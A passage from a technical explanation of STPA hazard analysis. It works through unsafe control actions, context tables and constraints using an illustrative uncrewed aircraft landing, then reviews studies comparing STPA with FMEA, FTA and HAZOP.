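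The table also shows gaps in the responsibilities. The automatic controller has no duty under SC-3, even though it can decide to abort, which uses fuel. SC-4 does not appear, so nobody is responsible for keeping an aircraft that is running out of fuel away from people. The engineers might give that job to the operator, who would then need a command for sending the aircraft to open ground.

Finding the crosswind gap depends on exact wording. If the analyst had written only "crosswind" under what the controller must know, sideslip might have looked like an adequate source. Thomas designed the case to contain this gap, so it shows how the step works but is not evidence that analysts would find such gaps on their own. The diagram also does not show how much the gap matters, because sideslip at altitude may be a good guide to the crosswind on most days. The unsafe commands and loss scenarios identified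 in the later steps show when sideslip is not a good guide.

### How much detail to draw

An operator's request to land might pass through a button, an encoder, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver on the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing this whole path as a single arrow at first. An analyst needs only one controller, one command and one controlled process to go on to the next step, so the analysis can begin before the engineers have chosen a radio. It also lets the team find broad problems before spending time on details.

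But too much abstraction can hide the problem. If the operator and the automatic controller shared one box called "flight control", the diagram would have a single process model and couldn't show how their models of the crosswind differ. An analyst should split a controller when its parts receive different information, have different responsibilities or could give conflicting commands. By that test, the operator and the automatic controller need separate boxes from the start. Two pilots in the same cockpit can share a box called "flight crew" until the analyst wants to know how they might misunderstand each other.

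In the workshop by Thomas and colleagues, the first diagram shows engineers sending a faulty online service the command to return to its previous version. A later diagram puts a "rollout manager" between the engineers and the service. This split gives the analyst a reason to ask whether the rollout manager might receive the command but not pass it on.

Each split also adds work, because the analyst has to examine every new command. McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed 33 commands even with their narrow scope. In the landing example, the automatic controller can stay as one box until the engineers want to know whether to change the part that estimates the crosswind or the part that decides whether to abort. Bowers and Thomas's diagram for a real flight test of a neural-network aircraft shows several people on the ground and several pieces of flight software separately.

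Commands also need the right level of detail. McCafferty and Bumgardner found "pedal input" too vague because pressing a pedal could steer the nose wheel, apply the brakes or move the rudder. "Rudder input" makes clear what the command acts on.

### Managers and regulators

Thomas puts operations management above the human operator in his introductory diagram. Managers send procedures down and receive reports back. In the landing example, managers might set the crosswind limit and the minimum fuel reserve, and a regulator might approve them. Bowers and Thomas find gaps in the operator's procedures, which the operator may have no authority to rewrite. If the analysis leaves out the people who write those procedures, the only remedy it identifies may be for the operator to take more care.

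On the other hand, a flight-test team may have no influence over the regulator and little knowledge of how managers make decisions. Commands from managers and regulators are also broader and slower than "abort landing", so the analyst has to work out what each means in practice. It makes sense to include managers and regulators when the people using the analysis can change what they do. Otherwise, the analyst can leave them out and record as assumptions the limits they set. A control structure with three boxes is enough to find that the controller lacks a crosswind reading, but explaining why nobody supplied one would probably require a fourth.

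### Common errors in the diagram

Engineers often start with a diagram of the system's parts, because they already have one. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team took the demonstrator's block diagram and removed the components that played no part in control. The result still looked like a block diagram, even after the team marked the command and feedback paths. The team made progress only when it reviewed each component's purpose with the design engineers. It had assumed that the "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller, but the unit was an Ethernet switch, which passes on messages and makes no decisions about the aircraft. As the team learned more, later versions alternated between too much and too little detail.

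A control structure is only a parts diagram if its boxes make no decisions and its arrows are named after a cable or a network. An analyst can test each box by asking what decisions it makes and what model of the process those decisions depend on. If there is no answer, the box is probably part of a communication path or of the controlled process.

Another common error is to draw feedback because it ought to exist. Vague labels make this easy to do. An arrow labelled "status" from the automatic controller to the operator would look complete, whereas the label "fuel level and landing confirmation" shows that the operator gets no crosswind estimate. An arrow can represent feedback that the designers intend to provide if the system is still being designed, and that feedback then becomes a requirement. Once the system is finished, somebody has to check that the signal exists.

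Documents and memory are not always enough for that check. Members of the demonstrator team insisted that a roll command did not move the aircraft's flaps. When they checked the documentation together, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained such a command but that it had been disabled. McCafferty and Bumgardner warn that a team may have to inspect software or test components to settle such questions.

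Drawing an arrow in the wrong direction usually does less harm than omitting it. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an analyst labels a command as feedback, the search for unsafe commands will skip it, but the later search for missing or delayed feedback should find the same problem. Analysts can't rely on that later search to catch an omitted arrow.

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, applied STPA to driverless vehicles in a quarry. An operator can take remote control of a vehicle from the fleet's central software and later hand it back. They object that even a correct control structure diagram shows the messages for these handovers but not the state each system is in, so analysts could miss a case in which the systems have conflicting information about who is in control. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording process models alongside the diagram,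 which helps analysts notice when these models conflict. The models do not show which sequence of messages would produce a conflict, so Baumgart and Punnekkat add Petri nets, a mathematical notation for tracing how a system moves from one state to another.

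## Finding unsafe control actions, their causes and the constraints that follow

In step 3, the analyst works out when each command in the control structure would lead to a hazard. This always depends on the circumstances, because engineers would not include a command that was never safe to use. The command "abort landing" protects an aircraft with plenty of fuel from a strong crosswind, but it may cause one that is almost out of fuel to crash.

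### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

A well-formed entry has five parts, which are the controller, the type (one of those four), the command, the context and a link to at least one hazard. Bowers and Thomas give one entry for "abort landing", which is that the controller gives it when fuel is too low. With that entry made more exact and some others added, an analyst's table might look like this:

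| Type | Unsafe control actions for "abort landing" |
|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The automatic controller does not give "abort landing" when the crosswind at the runway is above the limit [H-2]. |
| Not given | UCA-2: The automatic controller does not give "abort landing" when the runway is blocked [H-1]. |
| Given | UCA-3: The automatic controller gives "abort landing" when an abort would leave too little fuel for another approach [H-3]. |
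| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-4: The automatic controller gives "abort landing" too late, when the aircraft can no longer climb clear of obstacles [H-1]. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | None, because "abort landing" is a single command with no duration. |

The last type does apply to steering and throttle commands, which the controller gives continuously. These commands also have an amount and a direction, so the analyst considers whether they could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

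The context has to be the true state of the system. "The controller aborts when it wrongly believes the crosswind is strong" gives a reason for the abort, which belongs in step 4. "The controller aborts, causing a crash" gives a result but leaves out when the controller should not abort. The analyst keeps an entry on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, the operator can force a landing, but UCA-3 stays because the operator might not do so in time. An entry that matches none of the hazards may mean that step 1 missed a hazard.

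Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This is true in a narrow sense, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof does not cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe, so an analyst who never thought of a blocked runway could consider all four types and still miss UCA-2.

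### How two correct aborts lead to a hazard

UCA-3 needs a number for "too little fuel". Suppose the aircraft has 14 minutes of fuel when it starts its approach. An approach takes 5 minutes, whether the aircraft lands or aborts and flies back to the starting point.

The controller judges the crosswind too strong and aborts, which leaves 9 minutes of fuel. The operator requests another landing. The controller aborts again for the same reason, which leaves 4 minutes, too few for a third approach. The aircraft is now in the state H-3 describes, in the air with too little fuel to complete a landing. No part has failed, and both aborts followed the crosswind rule.

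If an approach takes A minutes and the aircraft starts one with F minutes of fuel, an abort leaves F − A. That has to be at least A for another approach, so an abort is unsafe when

F < 2A

which is 10 minutes in this case. The first abort was safe by this test because the aircraft had started that approach with 14 minutes. The second was not, because it had started with 9. Engineers might have set a low-fuel warning at 5 minutes, the amount needed for one approach. It would have sounded 4 minutes into the second approach, when the controller had probably already aborted.

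Bowers and Thomas list "re-request landing" among the operator's likely responses and note that the controller will abort again. They also list a "bad permanence assumption" about whether crosswind or low fuel takes priority. In the illustration, putting crosswind first is reasonable at 14 minutes but dangerous at 9.

### Context tables

An analyst who fills in the four types from memory may overlook a combination of circumstances. In his 2012 report, Thomas proposed context tables to make the search for these combinations systematic. The analyst lists the variables that matter to the hazards, gives each a small set of values, and writes one row for every combination. Engineers then mark the rows in which giving the command would be hazardous, and separately mark those in which not giving it would be hazardous. Extra columns can record whether giving the command too early or too late would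 be hazardous.

Software can generate the rows before a detailed design exists, because it needs only the hazards, controllers, commands and variables. Thomas calls the engineers' part "a trimming exercise", since they only have to remove the combinations that are not hazardous. But the rows cover only the listed variables. If nobody lists the position of other aircraft, no row will include an aircraft in the path of an aborted landing.

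For "abort landing", take three variables with two values each. Fuel is "low" if an abort would leave too little for another approach, and otherwise "enough". The crosswind at the runway is within the limit or above it, and the runway is clear or blocked. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts:

| Context | Fuel | Crosswind | Runway | Is giving the command hazardous? | Is withholding it hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
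| 1 | Enough | Within limit | Clear | No | No |
| 2 | Enough | Within limit | Blocked | No | Yes [H-1] |
| 3 | Enough | Above limit | Clear | No | Yes [H-2] |
| 4 | Enough | Above limit | Blocked | No | Yes [H-1, H-2] |
| 5 | Low | Within limit | Clear | Yes [H-3] | No |
| 6 | Low | Within limit | Blocked | Yes [H-3] | Yes [H-1] |
| 7 | Low | Above limit | Clear | Yes [H-3] | Yes [H-2] |
| 8 | Low | Above limit | Blocked | Yes [H-3] | Yes [H-1, H-2] |

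Let G be the set of contexts in which giving the command is hazardous, and W the set in which withholding it is hazardous. Then

G = {5, 6, 7, 8}

W = {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8}

G contains every context with low fuel. W contains every context with a strong crosswind or a blocked runway.

### When both choices are hazardous

A rule for the command has to tell the controller, in each context, either to give it or to withhold it. A safe rule would withhold the command everywhere in G and give it everywhere in W. Such a rule exists only if the two sets do not overlap:

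G ∩ W = ∅

For the landing, G ∩ W = {6, 7, 8}. In context 7, with low fuel and a strong crosswind, aborting leads to H-3 and continuing leads to H-2. Programmers can't fix this by improving the logic of "abort landing", because both available options are hazardous. Thomas uses the same check, written in formal logic, and points out that software can detect such conflicts but usually can't resolve them.

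In his 2013 dissertation, Thomas says engineers can sometimes rank the hazards and accept the lesser one, but should generally look for a design that avoids both. One of his examples is a train door controller in an emergency while the train is moving. Opening the doors could let passengers fall out, and keeping them closed could trap passengers inside. He suggests a solution that goes beyond the door command, in which passengers move to another car, the train stops, and only then do the doors open.

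*Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides by Thomas, describes a harder case, in which a valve can shut off the steam leaving a nuclear plant's steam generator. Four two-valued variables give 16 contexts, and in 7 of them it is hazardous either to close the valve or to leave it open. In those seven, something has ruptured and the plant's other support systems are inadequate. An open valve may let contamination spread, but closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. Thomas suggests that it may be best to leave the valve open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution. In the dissertation he adds that experts on the plant should review this assumption.

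To keep the aircraft out of context 7 when landing, the engineers could require it to leave for another airfield while it still has enough fuel to get there. They could also have the crosswind at the runway reported before each approach, so that the aircraft does not spend 5 minutes on an approach when it can't land. If context 7 occurs anyway, somebody has to choose the lesser hazard. A rough landing is probably better than running out of fuel in the air, but that depends on how strong the crosswind is. A table with only two values for crosswind treats a wind just above the limit like one at twice the limit, so the engineers might split "above limit" into two values.

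A context table also covers only one decision at a time. In context 3, with enough fuel and a strong crosswind, aborting is the only safe choice. But in the illustration, that abort reduces the aircraft's fuel from 14 minutes to 9, so if the wind has not changed, the aircraft starts its next approach in context 7. To see this, the analyst has to follow the aircraft from one row to another, or add a variable such as the number of earlier aborts.

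### How the tables grow and how analysts shorten them

With k two-valued variables there are 2^k contexts, and engineers have to make two judgements about each. For n commands, the number of judgements is

n × 2 × 2^k

The landing has five commands, if steering and throttle count separately. With three variables, that makes 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 judgements, and with ten variables, 10,240. Giving each variable more values also increases the total. In his slides, Thomas includes "unknown" as a value for each of the door controller's variables. Doing the same for the landing would increase its 8 contexts to 27. "Unknown" describes what the controller knows, not the true state of the aircraft, so it doesn't belong in an unsafe control action. But it is useful for deciding what the controller should do when a reading is missing.

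Thomas describes several ways to keep the tables manageable:

- **Broader variables.** "Emergency" can replace separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas.
- **Fewer values.** Speed is continuous, but for the train doors it may be enough to know whether the train is moving.
- **"Doesn't matter" cells.** If the train is moving, keeping the doors closed is not hazardous, whatever the other three variables are. One row can therefore replace eight, and a table of 16 rows shrinks to six.
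- **Rules.** An engineer can state that closing the steam valve is hazardous whenever the support systems are inadequate, and software then fills in half of the 16 rows. Thomas reports that a few rules have been enough for tables with hundreds of rows. The software can also find rows that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other.
- **Generated detail.** Once engineers have defined how sensor readings determine a variable such as "train is moving", software can produce the detailed table from the simple one.

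The analyst can use "doesn't matter" cells to reduce the table for giving "abort landing" to two rows, because only fuel affects the answer. The table for withholding it needs three rows. The conflict in context 7 remains, but the analyst has to compare the two tables to find it.

Each of these shortcuts relies on a judgement that could be wrong. The values "door open" and "door closed" leave out a door that is partly open. A broad variable can also combine cases that need different responses. A fire on the platform is an emergency in the ordinary sense, but opening the doors would put the passengers in more danger. Thomas defines "emergency" as any condition that requires passengers to evacuate, which excludes that fire as long as they are safer on the train. Another analyst who reused the column without its definition could get the answer wrong.

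### Why the controller aborts and the operator does not override it

In step 4, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could happen. The analyst also looks for ways a safe command could fail to take effect, because a hazard can arise even if every controller gives the right commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper on the risk of losing control of AI, keeps these two categories from the handbook.

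For UCA-3, Bowers and Thomas work backward from the abort. The controller infers from high sideslip at altitude that the crosswind is too strong. Its rule is then to abort immediately, before the aircraft has descended far enough for a better measurement.

To see how this could lead to the hazard, suppose the crosswind limit is 15 knots. The controller infers a crosswind of 22 knots from the sideslip at altitude, but the crosswind at the runway is only 10. The controller aborts the first approach, and the aircraft starts the second with 9 minutes of fuel. This is context 5, with low fuel, an acceptable crosswind and a clear runway, so the aircraft should land. But the controller's crosswind estimate is above the limit, and its rule doesn't depend on fuel, so it aborts again.

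Landing is safe in context 5, so there is no design conflict, and a correct crosswind reading would prevent this second abort. A correct reading would not resolve the conflict in context 7, where the crosswind really is too strong.

The operator could still prevent the hazard by forcing a landing. The corresponding entry might be:

- UCA-5: The remote operator does not give "force landing" when the controller is about to abort, an abort would leave too little fuel for another approach, and the aircraft could land safely [H-3].

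Bowers and Thomas explain this through the operator's beliefs. The operator knows that fuel is low but expects a landing because the ground report was favourable. The operator gets no warning before the abort, and by the time they see the aircraft climb away, it's too late to force that landing.

The operator knows the wind conditions but misjudges what the controller will do. The accurate ground report makes an override less likely, because the operator sees no reason for one. If the report had warned of a strong crosswind, the operator might have expected an abort and considered forcing a landing. Training operators to read the ground report more carefully would therefore not help.

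A full scenario connects all these causes. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing factors such as "misleading sideslip" or "missing warning" on their own, because the analyst may then overlook how they combine. High sideslip alone would not cause H-3 if the operator knew about the controller's estimate and could overrule it in time.

The other category covers commands that don't take effect. The operator might send "force landing" in time, but the satellite link could delay it until after the controller has aborted the landing. Or the command might arrive in time but the controller could abort anyway, because the programmers gave "abort landing" priority over everything else. In both cases the aircraft ends up with too little fuel, even though the operator did the right thing.

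### Thomas's formal scenarios

The handbook explains where to look for causes, but it gives the analyst no fixed wording for a scenario like the one for an unsafe control action. Some users found this step ad hoc, and beginners could get stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a more formal method. The analyst starts from an unsafe control action and writes four broad scenarios, one for each part of the control loop. Applied to UCA-3, they could be:

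| Class | Scenario for UCA-3 | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The fuel reading correctly shows that an abort would leave too little fuel, but the controller aborts. | The crosswind rule takes no account of fuel. |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | An abort would leave too little fuel, but the fuel reading does not show this. | The reading is out of date. |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller does not give "abort landing", but the aircraft receives it. | A delayed command from the previous approach arrives. |
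| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The aircraft does not receive "abort landing", but it climbs away from the runway anyway. | The throttle sticks open. |

The wording of each class changes with the type of unsafe control action. UCA-5 is about a command the operator does not give. Its class 3 wording is therefore that the operator gives "force landing" but the controller does not receive it. In class 4, the controller receives the command but does not land the aircraft. Thomas provides 16 templates, one for each of the four classes under each of the four types.

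The analyst next looks for causes of each broad scenario, both with and without a failed part. The analyst can ask people who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes for one class of scenario in a project Thomas describes. For a more thorough search, the analyst can use Thomas's general model of a controller and look for causes in the controller's responsibilities, decision rule, beliefs, interpretation of information, current mode and other inputs.

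The crosswind problem comes up under "other inputs". In class 1, the fuel reading is correct, but the controller's other information may not be. The analyst looks for another input that could make the controller abort and finds the sideslip measurement. Under Thomas's stopping rule, a class 1 scenario ends at the boundary of the controller. The analyst therefore leaves the question of why sideslip at altitude misrepresents the crosswind at the runway to class 2, which deals with feedback. Without such a rule, two analysts could easily describe the same problem in different places or keep adding causes indefinitely.

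Another difference is that the analyst looks for solutions twice, once after writing the broad scenarios and again after finding detailed causes. For class 1, the engineers could decide that the controller must take fuel into account before aborting, even if they don't yet know which sensor or line of code might cause the problem. This can save a lot of work early in a project, because changing the overall design may remove a group of detailed scenarios.

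Thomas demonstrates the method on Mars Polar Lander. The unsafe control action is that the software shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air. In class 2, the touchdown signal does not show that the lander is in the air. If the sensor has not failed, it must have detected enough vibration to produce the signal. The analyst can therefore ask the engineers what could cause that much vibration during the descent, and somebody who knew about the leg tests could answer that the legs cause it when they unfold. The analyst's question is more specific than "What could go wrong with the touchdown sensor?", and asking it requires no knowledge of the legs. Thomas already knew the answer, though, so the example shows that the method can lead to the fault but not that it would have done so in 1998.

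Thomas says that the four classes are already in the handbook, where unsafe controller behaviour and inadequate feedback explain unsafe control actions, and problems in the control path or the controlled process explain why a command does not take effect. He adds fixed wording, an order of work, a stopping rule and a way to review the result. A reviewer can check whether each unsafe control action has all four scenarios without knowing much about the system. This check shows that the analyst considered every part of the loop, but not that they found every cause.

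In his slides *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) reports eight years of trials in areas such as nuclear power, aviation, cars and software. He says the new approach found previously overlooked scenarios in every case. He also says it has more rules and takes longer to teach and learn, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. The results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developer, and he does not separate the effect of the method from that of analysing a system again. A second team using the old approach might also have found something new.

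### Constraints on the controller, the feedback and the procedures

The simplest way to get a constraint is to invert an unsafe control action. UCA-3 becomes "The controller must not give 'abort landing' when an abort would leave too little fuel for another approach". UCA-1 becomes "The controller must give 'abort landing' when the crosswind at the runway is above the limit". In context 7, the controller cannot obey both. Even in context 5, it can't obey the fuel constraint reliably while its rule ignores fuel. The engineers therefore also need constraints that deal with the causes in the scenarios. They might write:

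- C-1 (controller): Before each approach, the controller must calculate whether an abort would leave enough fuel for another approach, and tell the operator the result [UCA-3, UCA-5].
- C-2 (controller): The controller must not abort because of sideslip measured above a set height [UCA-3].
- C-3 (feedback): The controller must receive a recent measurement of the crosswind at the runway before and during each approach [UCA-1, UCA-3].
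- C-4 (feedback): The operator must receive the controller's crosswind estimate, and a warning of any planned abort early enough to force a landing [UCA-5].
- C-5 (procedure): After an abort, the operator must find out why the controller aborted before requesting another landing [UCA-3, UCA-5].
- C-6 (procedure): If the aircraft has enough fuel for only one more approach, the operator must decide before it starts whether to land despite a strong crosswind or fly to another airfield [UCA-3, UCA-5].

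With the illustrative figures, C-3 would prevent the first abort because the controller would receive the reading of 10 knots, and the aircraft would land with 9 minutes of fuel left. With C-5 alone, the operator would learn about the estimate of 22 knots after the first abort and could force a landing on the second approach, with 4 minutes left. That landing would depend on the operator acting correctly under pressure. C-6 is needed for context 7, where both choices are hazardous even with a perfect crosswind reading.

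Updating the links in brackets by hand, and later extending them to tests, is laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using a language model to help.

Ordinary wording can still leave a constraint ambiguous. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate unsafe control actions into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Let c mean that the hazardous context holds, and a that the controller sends the command. If sending it is hazardous, the constraint is

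at every moment, c ⇒ ¬a

If not sending a command in a given context is hazardous, the constraint can mean that the controller must send the command at every moment while the context lasts (c ⇒ a), or that it must send the command at least once during that time. The first reading suits a command such as continuous braking. The second suits "abort landing", but a command sent at the last moment would also satisfy it, so the analyst needs a separate constraint against sending it too late. In Petzold and von Hanxleden's version, the controller must send the command as soon as the context begins.

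They use these formulas to generate a model of the controller's behaviour automatically, assuming that engineers have already resolved any contradictory entries. For the landing, the engineers would first have to resolve the entries for contexts 6, 7 and 8.

Safety constraints also do not ensure that a system does its job. In Thomas's train example, keeping the doors closed at an ordinary stop leads to none of the listed hazards, so the safety constraints do not require the doors to open. Thomas therefore adds the commands the system needs for its normal functions and checks whether any would be hazardous in the same context. Petzold and von Hanxleden add "desired control actions" for the same reason.

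New constraints can create new hazards, so the engineers have to analyse them too. Once C-3 gives the controller a runway reading, it may disagree with the sideslip estimate, and the controller needs a rule for which to believe. C-4 makes it easier for the operator to force a landing, which adds another entry to the table:

- UCA-6: The remote operator gives "force landing" when the runway is blocked [H-1].

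An operator who is thinking about fuel and wind might not know about a vehicle on the runway. The engineers could let "force landing" override the crosswind rule but not an abort for an obstacle. That would prevent this collision, but an aircraft low on fuel would have to abort if the runway were blocked. The operator would then need a command to send the aircraft to open ground, which the control structure still lacks.

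## What comparisons with other methods have found

Researchers have investigated whether STPA finds more than FMEA, FTA or HAZOP for the same effort, using a controlled experiment, separate analyses of the same system, and tests against past incidents. Regulators and companies have also described their own experience. Most of these accounts favour STPA, but many come from people who developed or teach it, and one of the more independent studies found STPA and FMEA about equally good.

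### A controlled experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FTA and FMEA at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three teams of seven. The teams analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each team used every method once and analysed every system once, so a strong team could not bias the result towards one method. Each team had two hours of training before each task and two hours to carry it out, and had to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

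| Average of three team results | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

All the differences in what the authors call effectiveness were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal, was 0.001 for STPA against FTA, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against FTA. STPA also took significantly longer than FTA (p = 0.002) and FMEA (p = 0.006). The students rated STPA as more applicable to the task than FMEA, but found all three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

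STPA's lead over FMEA is smaller once time is taken into account. Its average share was 36 per cent larger, but the teams spent 23 per cent longer on it, so its share per minute was only about 10 per cent larger. But the STPA teams used almost all of their two hours, so they may have had to stop early and might have found more with extra time.

STPA's 44 per cent is its share of everything the teams wrote down, not the proportion of the necessary requirements that they found. If all three teams had listed the same ten requirements, each method would have scored 33 per cent, even if the system needed only those ten. The total must include repeats, unless no two teams ever wrote the same requirement for the same system, because the three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent. If the researchers had counted each requirement once, any that teams found with two methods would have raised both shares,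 and the sum would be higher.

Because the shares have to add up to 100 per cent, one team's long list lowers the other teams' scores. This also weakens the significance tests, which assume that the results are independent. There were also only nine results, three for each method.

Covering more types of requirement might be better evidence than writing more requirements, but in this study STPA's lead over FMEA in types covered is small compared with the variation between teams. The researchers also took some of the types from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which includes missing feedback. STPA teams look for those flaws, so the measure may favour STPA.

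The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners with written instructions produce more requirements with STPA. It can't show whether the extra requirements were correct, whether they would have prevented an accident, or whether experienced analysts would get the same result.

### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer then carried out an FMEA from the same documents, without seeing Sulaman's results. They estimate that the two analyses took about the same time.

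Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA and Beer found 21 with FMEA, for a total of 30 different hazards. They use "hazard" loosely, since most of the entries are failures, or signals that are wrong or missing, rather than states of the whole car.

According to the paper's text, 13 hazards are common to both methods, 9 are unique to STPA and 8 are unique to FMEA, but the item-by-item table gives 11, 11 and 8. The counts differ because two broad STPA entries each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries. This leaves 11 hazards unique to STPA instead of 9.

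The STPA included unwanted automatic braking caused by a false collision signal, which the FMEA did not. Only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Beer gave this failure a risk score of 80 out of 125, the highest in the analysis. The FMEA also included an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors.

Which method found more hazards depends on how finely one counts. Three of STPA's 11 unique entries describe unwanted automatic braking, each starting from a different signal or part. Two more describe a failure to reduce engine torque, which the FMEA had also found by another route. Merging entries with the same outcome would cut STPA's unique hazards from 11 to about 7. Keeping them separate is also defensible, because they have different causes and may need different fixes. But a method that examines every signal in turn will produce many such entries,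 which raises its total in a simple count.

Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, and a hazard could belong to several types. Software errors made up 8 of the 11 hazards unique to STPA and 5 of the 8 unique to FMEA. This counts against the claim that FMEA can't find software errors, although Beer used a version of FMEA adapted for software. Interactions between components accounted for two of the hazards unique to STPA and none of those unique to FMEA. Leveson's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the numbers are tiny. Neither analyst recorded any human errors, which the researchers attributed to the driver's small role in the system.

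They saw a clearer advantage for STPA in the causes it gave for each hazard, which were more detailed and more often included delayed or lost messages. FMEA was better at ranking risks, because its analyst multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and STPA has no such step.

The study had one analyst for each method, so it can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, and Sulaman had five years in safety research. Two other analysts might have produced the opposite result.

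The overlap is more informative than the totals. If matching entries are merged, Beer found 19 hazards with FMEA, and Sulaman had found 11 of them (58 per cent). Beer found 11 of Sulaman's 22 (50 per cent). Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the two searches were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total number of hazards would be about

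N = (22 × 19) / 11 = 38

Both analysts would then have missed about eight hazards. The real number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious to everyone, so the analysts' findings overlap more than they would by chance.

This result conflicts with the view that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. Sulaman and colleagues cite a study that reached that conclusion, in which Ishimatsu and colleagues compared an STPA of a Japanese cargo spacecraft with the fault trees used to certify it. They also point out that STPA's developers, or people involved in its development, made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

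### Emergency braking and functional hazard analysis

Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods for a car's automatic emergency brakes. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks at how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause problems. The paper assesses the methods with a model that researchers use to study why people accept a new technology. This can help a team judge which method its members would be willing and able to use, but it does not establish which would find the most hazards. The paper also discusses combining the methods.

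Functional hazard analysis (FHA) is closer to STPA than FMEA is, because it starts from a system's functions rather than its parts. The analyst lists the functions, such as "slow the aircraft", and works out what would happen if each one were lost or went wrong. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compared FHA with STPA for systems made up of several interacting software-intensive systems. They examined how each method works, how it deals with interactions, and what kind of requirements it produces, and concluded that STPA was the better choice.

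*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises a comparison by Kip Johnson at MIT and the US Air Force. Separate expert teams used FHA and STPA to analyse an uncrewed aircraft that detects and avoids other aircraft. Johnson sorted the ways in which several controllers can fail to coordinate into nine categories. The FHA covered none of the scenarios in five categories, and in the other four it missed 55 per cent of the scenarios that the STPA had found.

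The gap is large, and it makes sense that a list of functions would be a poor guide to conflicts between controllers. But the 55 per cent is measured against what the STPA found, so STPA scores 100 per cent by definition, and anything only the FHA team found would not affect the figure. Johnson was also extending STPA to deal with coordination at the time, so the test covered the kind of problem STPA should handle best.

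### Tests against real events

A known accident or incident gives researchers at least one hazard that everyone agrees was real, which the other comparisons lack. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the US electricity industry, was involved in a test of this kind on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. In slides for the US nuclear regulator, *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, Thomas (2018) describes the test as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident. Thomas reports that no component had failed in the real event and that STPA identified the problem.

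Thomas and Van Houdt describe what seems to be the same test. Teams of professionals separately applied STPA, FTA and FMEA to a cooling system and its automation, without knowing what had later gone wrong. Only STPA revealed the flaws behind the real incidents, which included unsafe automation in some circumstances, unstated assumptions about the operators, and faulty procedures.

This design is better than counting hazards, because the analysts were professionals and did not know the answer. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many teams took part, how many hours they spent, how many false alarms they raised, or how a finding was judged to match the event. The organisers also chose an event in which no component failed, the kind STPA was designed to find. If they had chosen an accident caused by two pumps wearing out together, FTA might have done just as well.

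EPRI's research found that no single method in its current form, including STPA, dealt with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants.

The strongest evidence that STPA can anticipate an event comes from aircraft engines. Some airliners have a system that shuts down an engine if it is stuck at high thrust when the pilots have asked for low thrust, for example during an abandoned take-off. In 2014, an engineer at Rolls-Royce published an STPA of one such system, which had already passed the usual safety assessments and two years of flight tests. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the analysis found that a single underlying fault could have catastrophic effects, that it identified 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and that the company had to change the design.

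Other aircraft had systems with the same purpose, which regulators had approved without an STPA. In *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, vanHoudt and Thomas describe how one of these systems shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016. It happened again on another aircraft in 2018. The second aircraft had landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff found no failed component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws in these systems exactly matched the ones that analysts had found with STPA.

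The 2014 analysis came before both events, so hindsight can't explain it, but it is less clear how precise the prediction was. The analysis covered a different system with the same purpose, and Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, helped judge that the flaws matched. An analysis that lists more than 30 causes also has a better chance of matching a later event than one that lists three. To judge the accuracy of the 2014 analysis, one would need to know how many of the other causes were real and how many the older methods had already identified.

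### The FAA's evaluation and the 737 MAX

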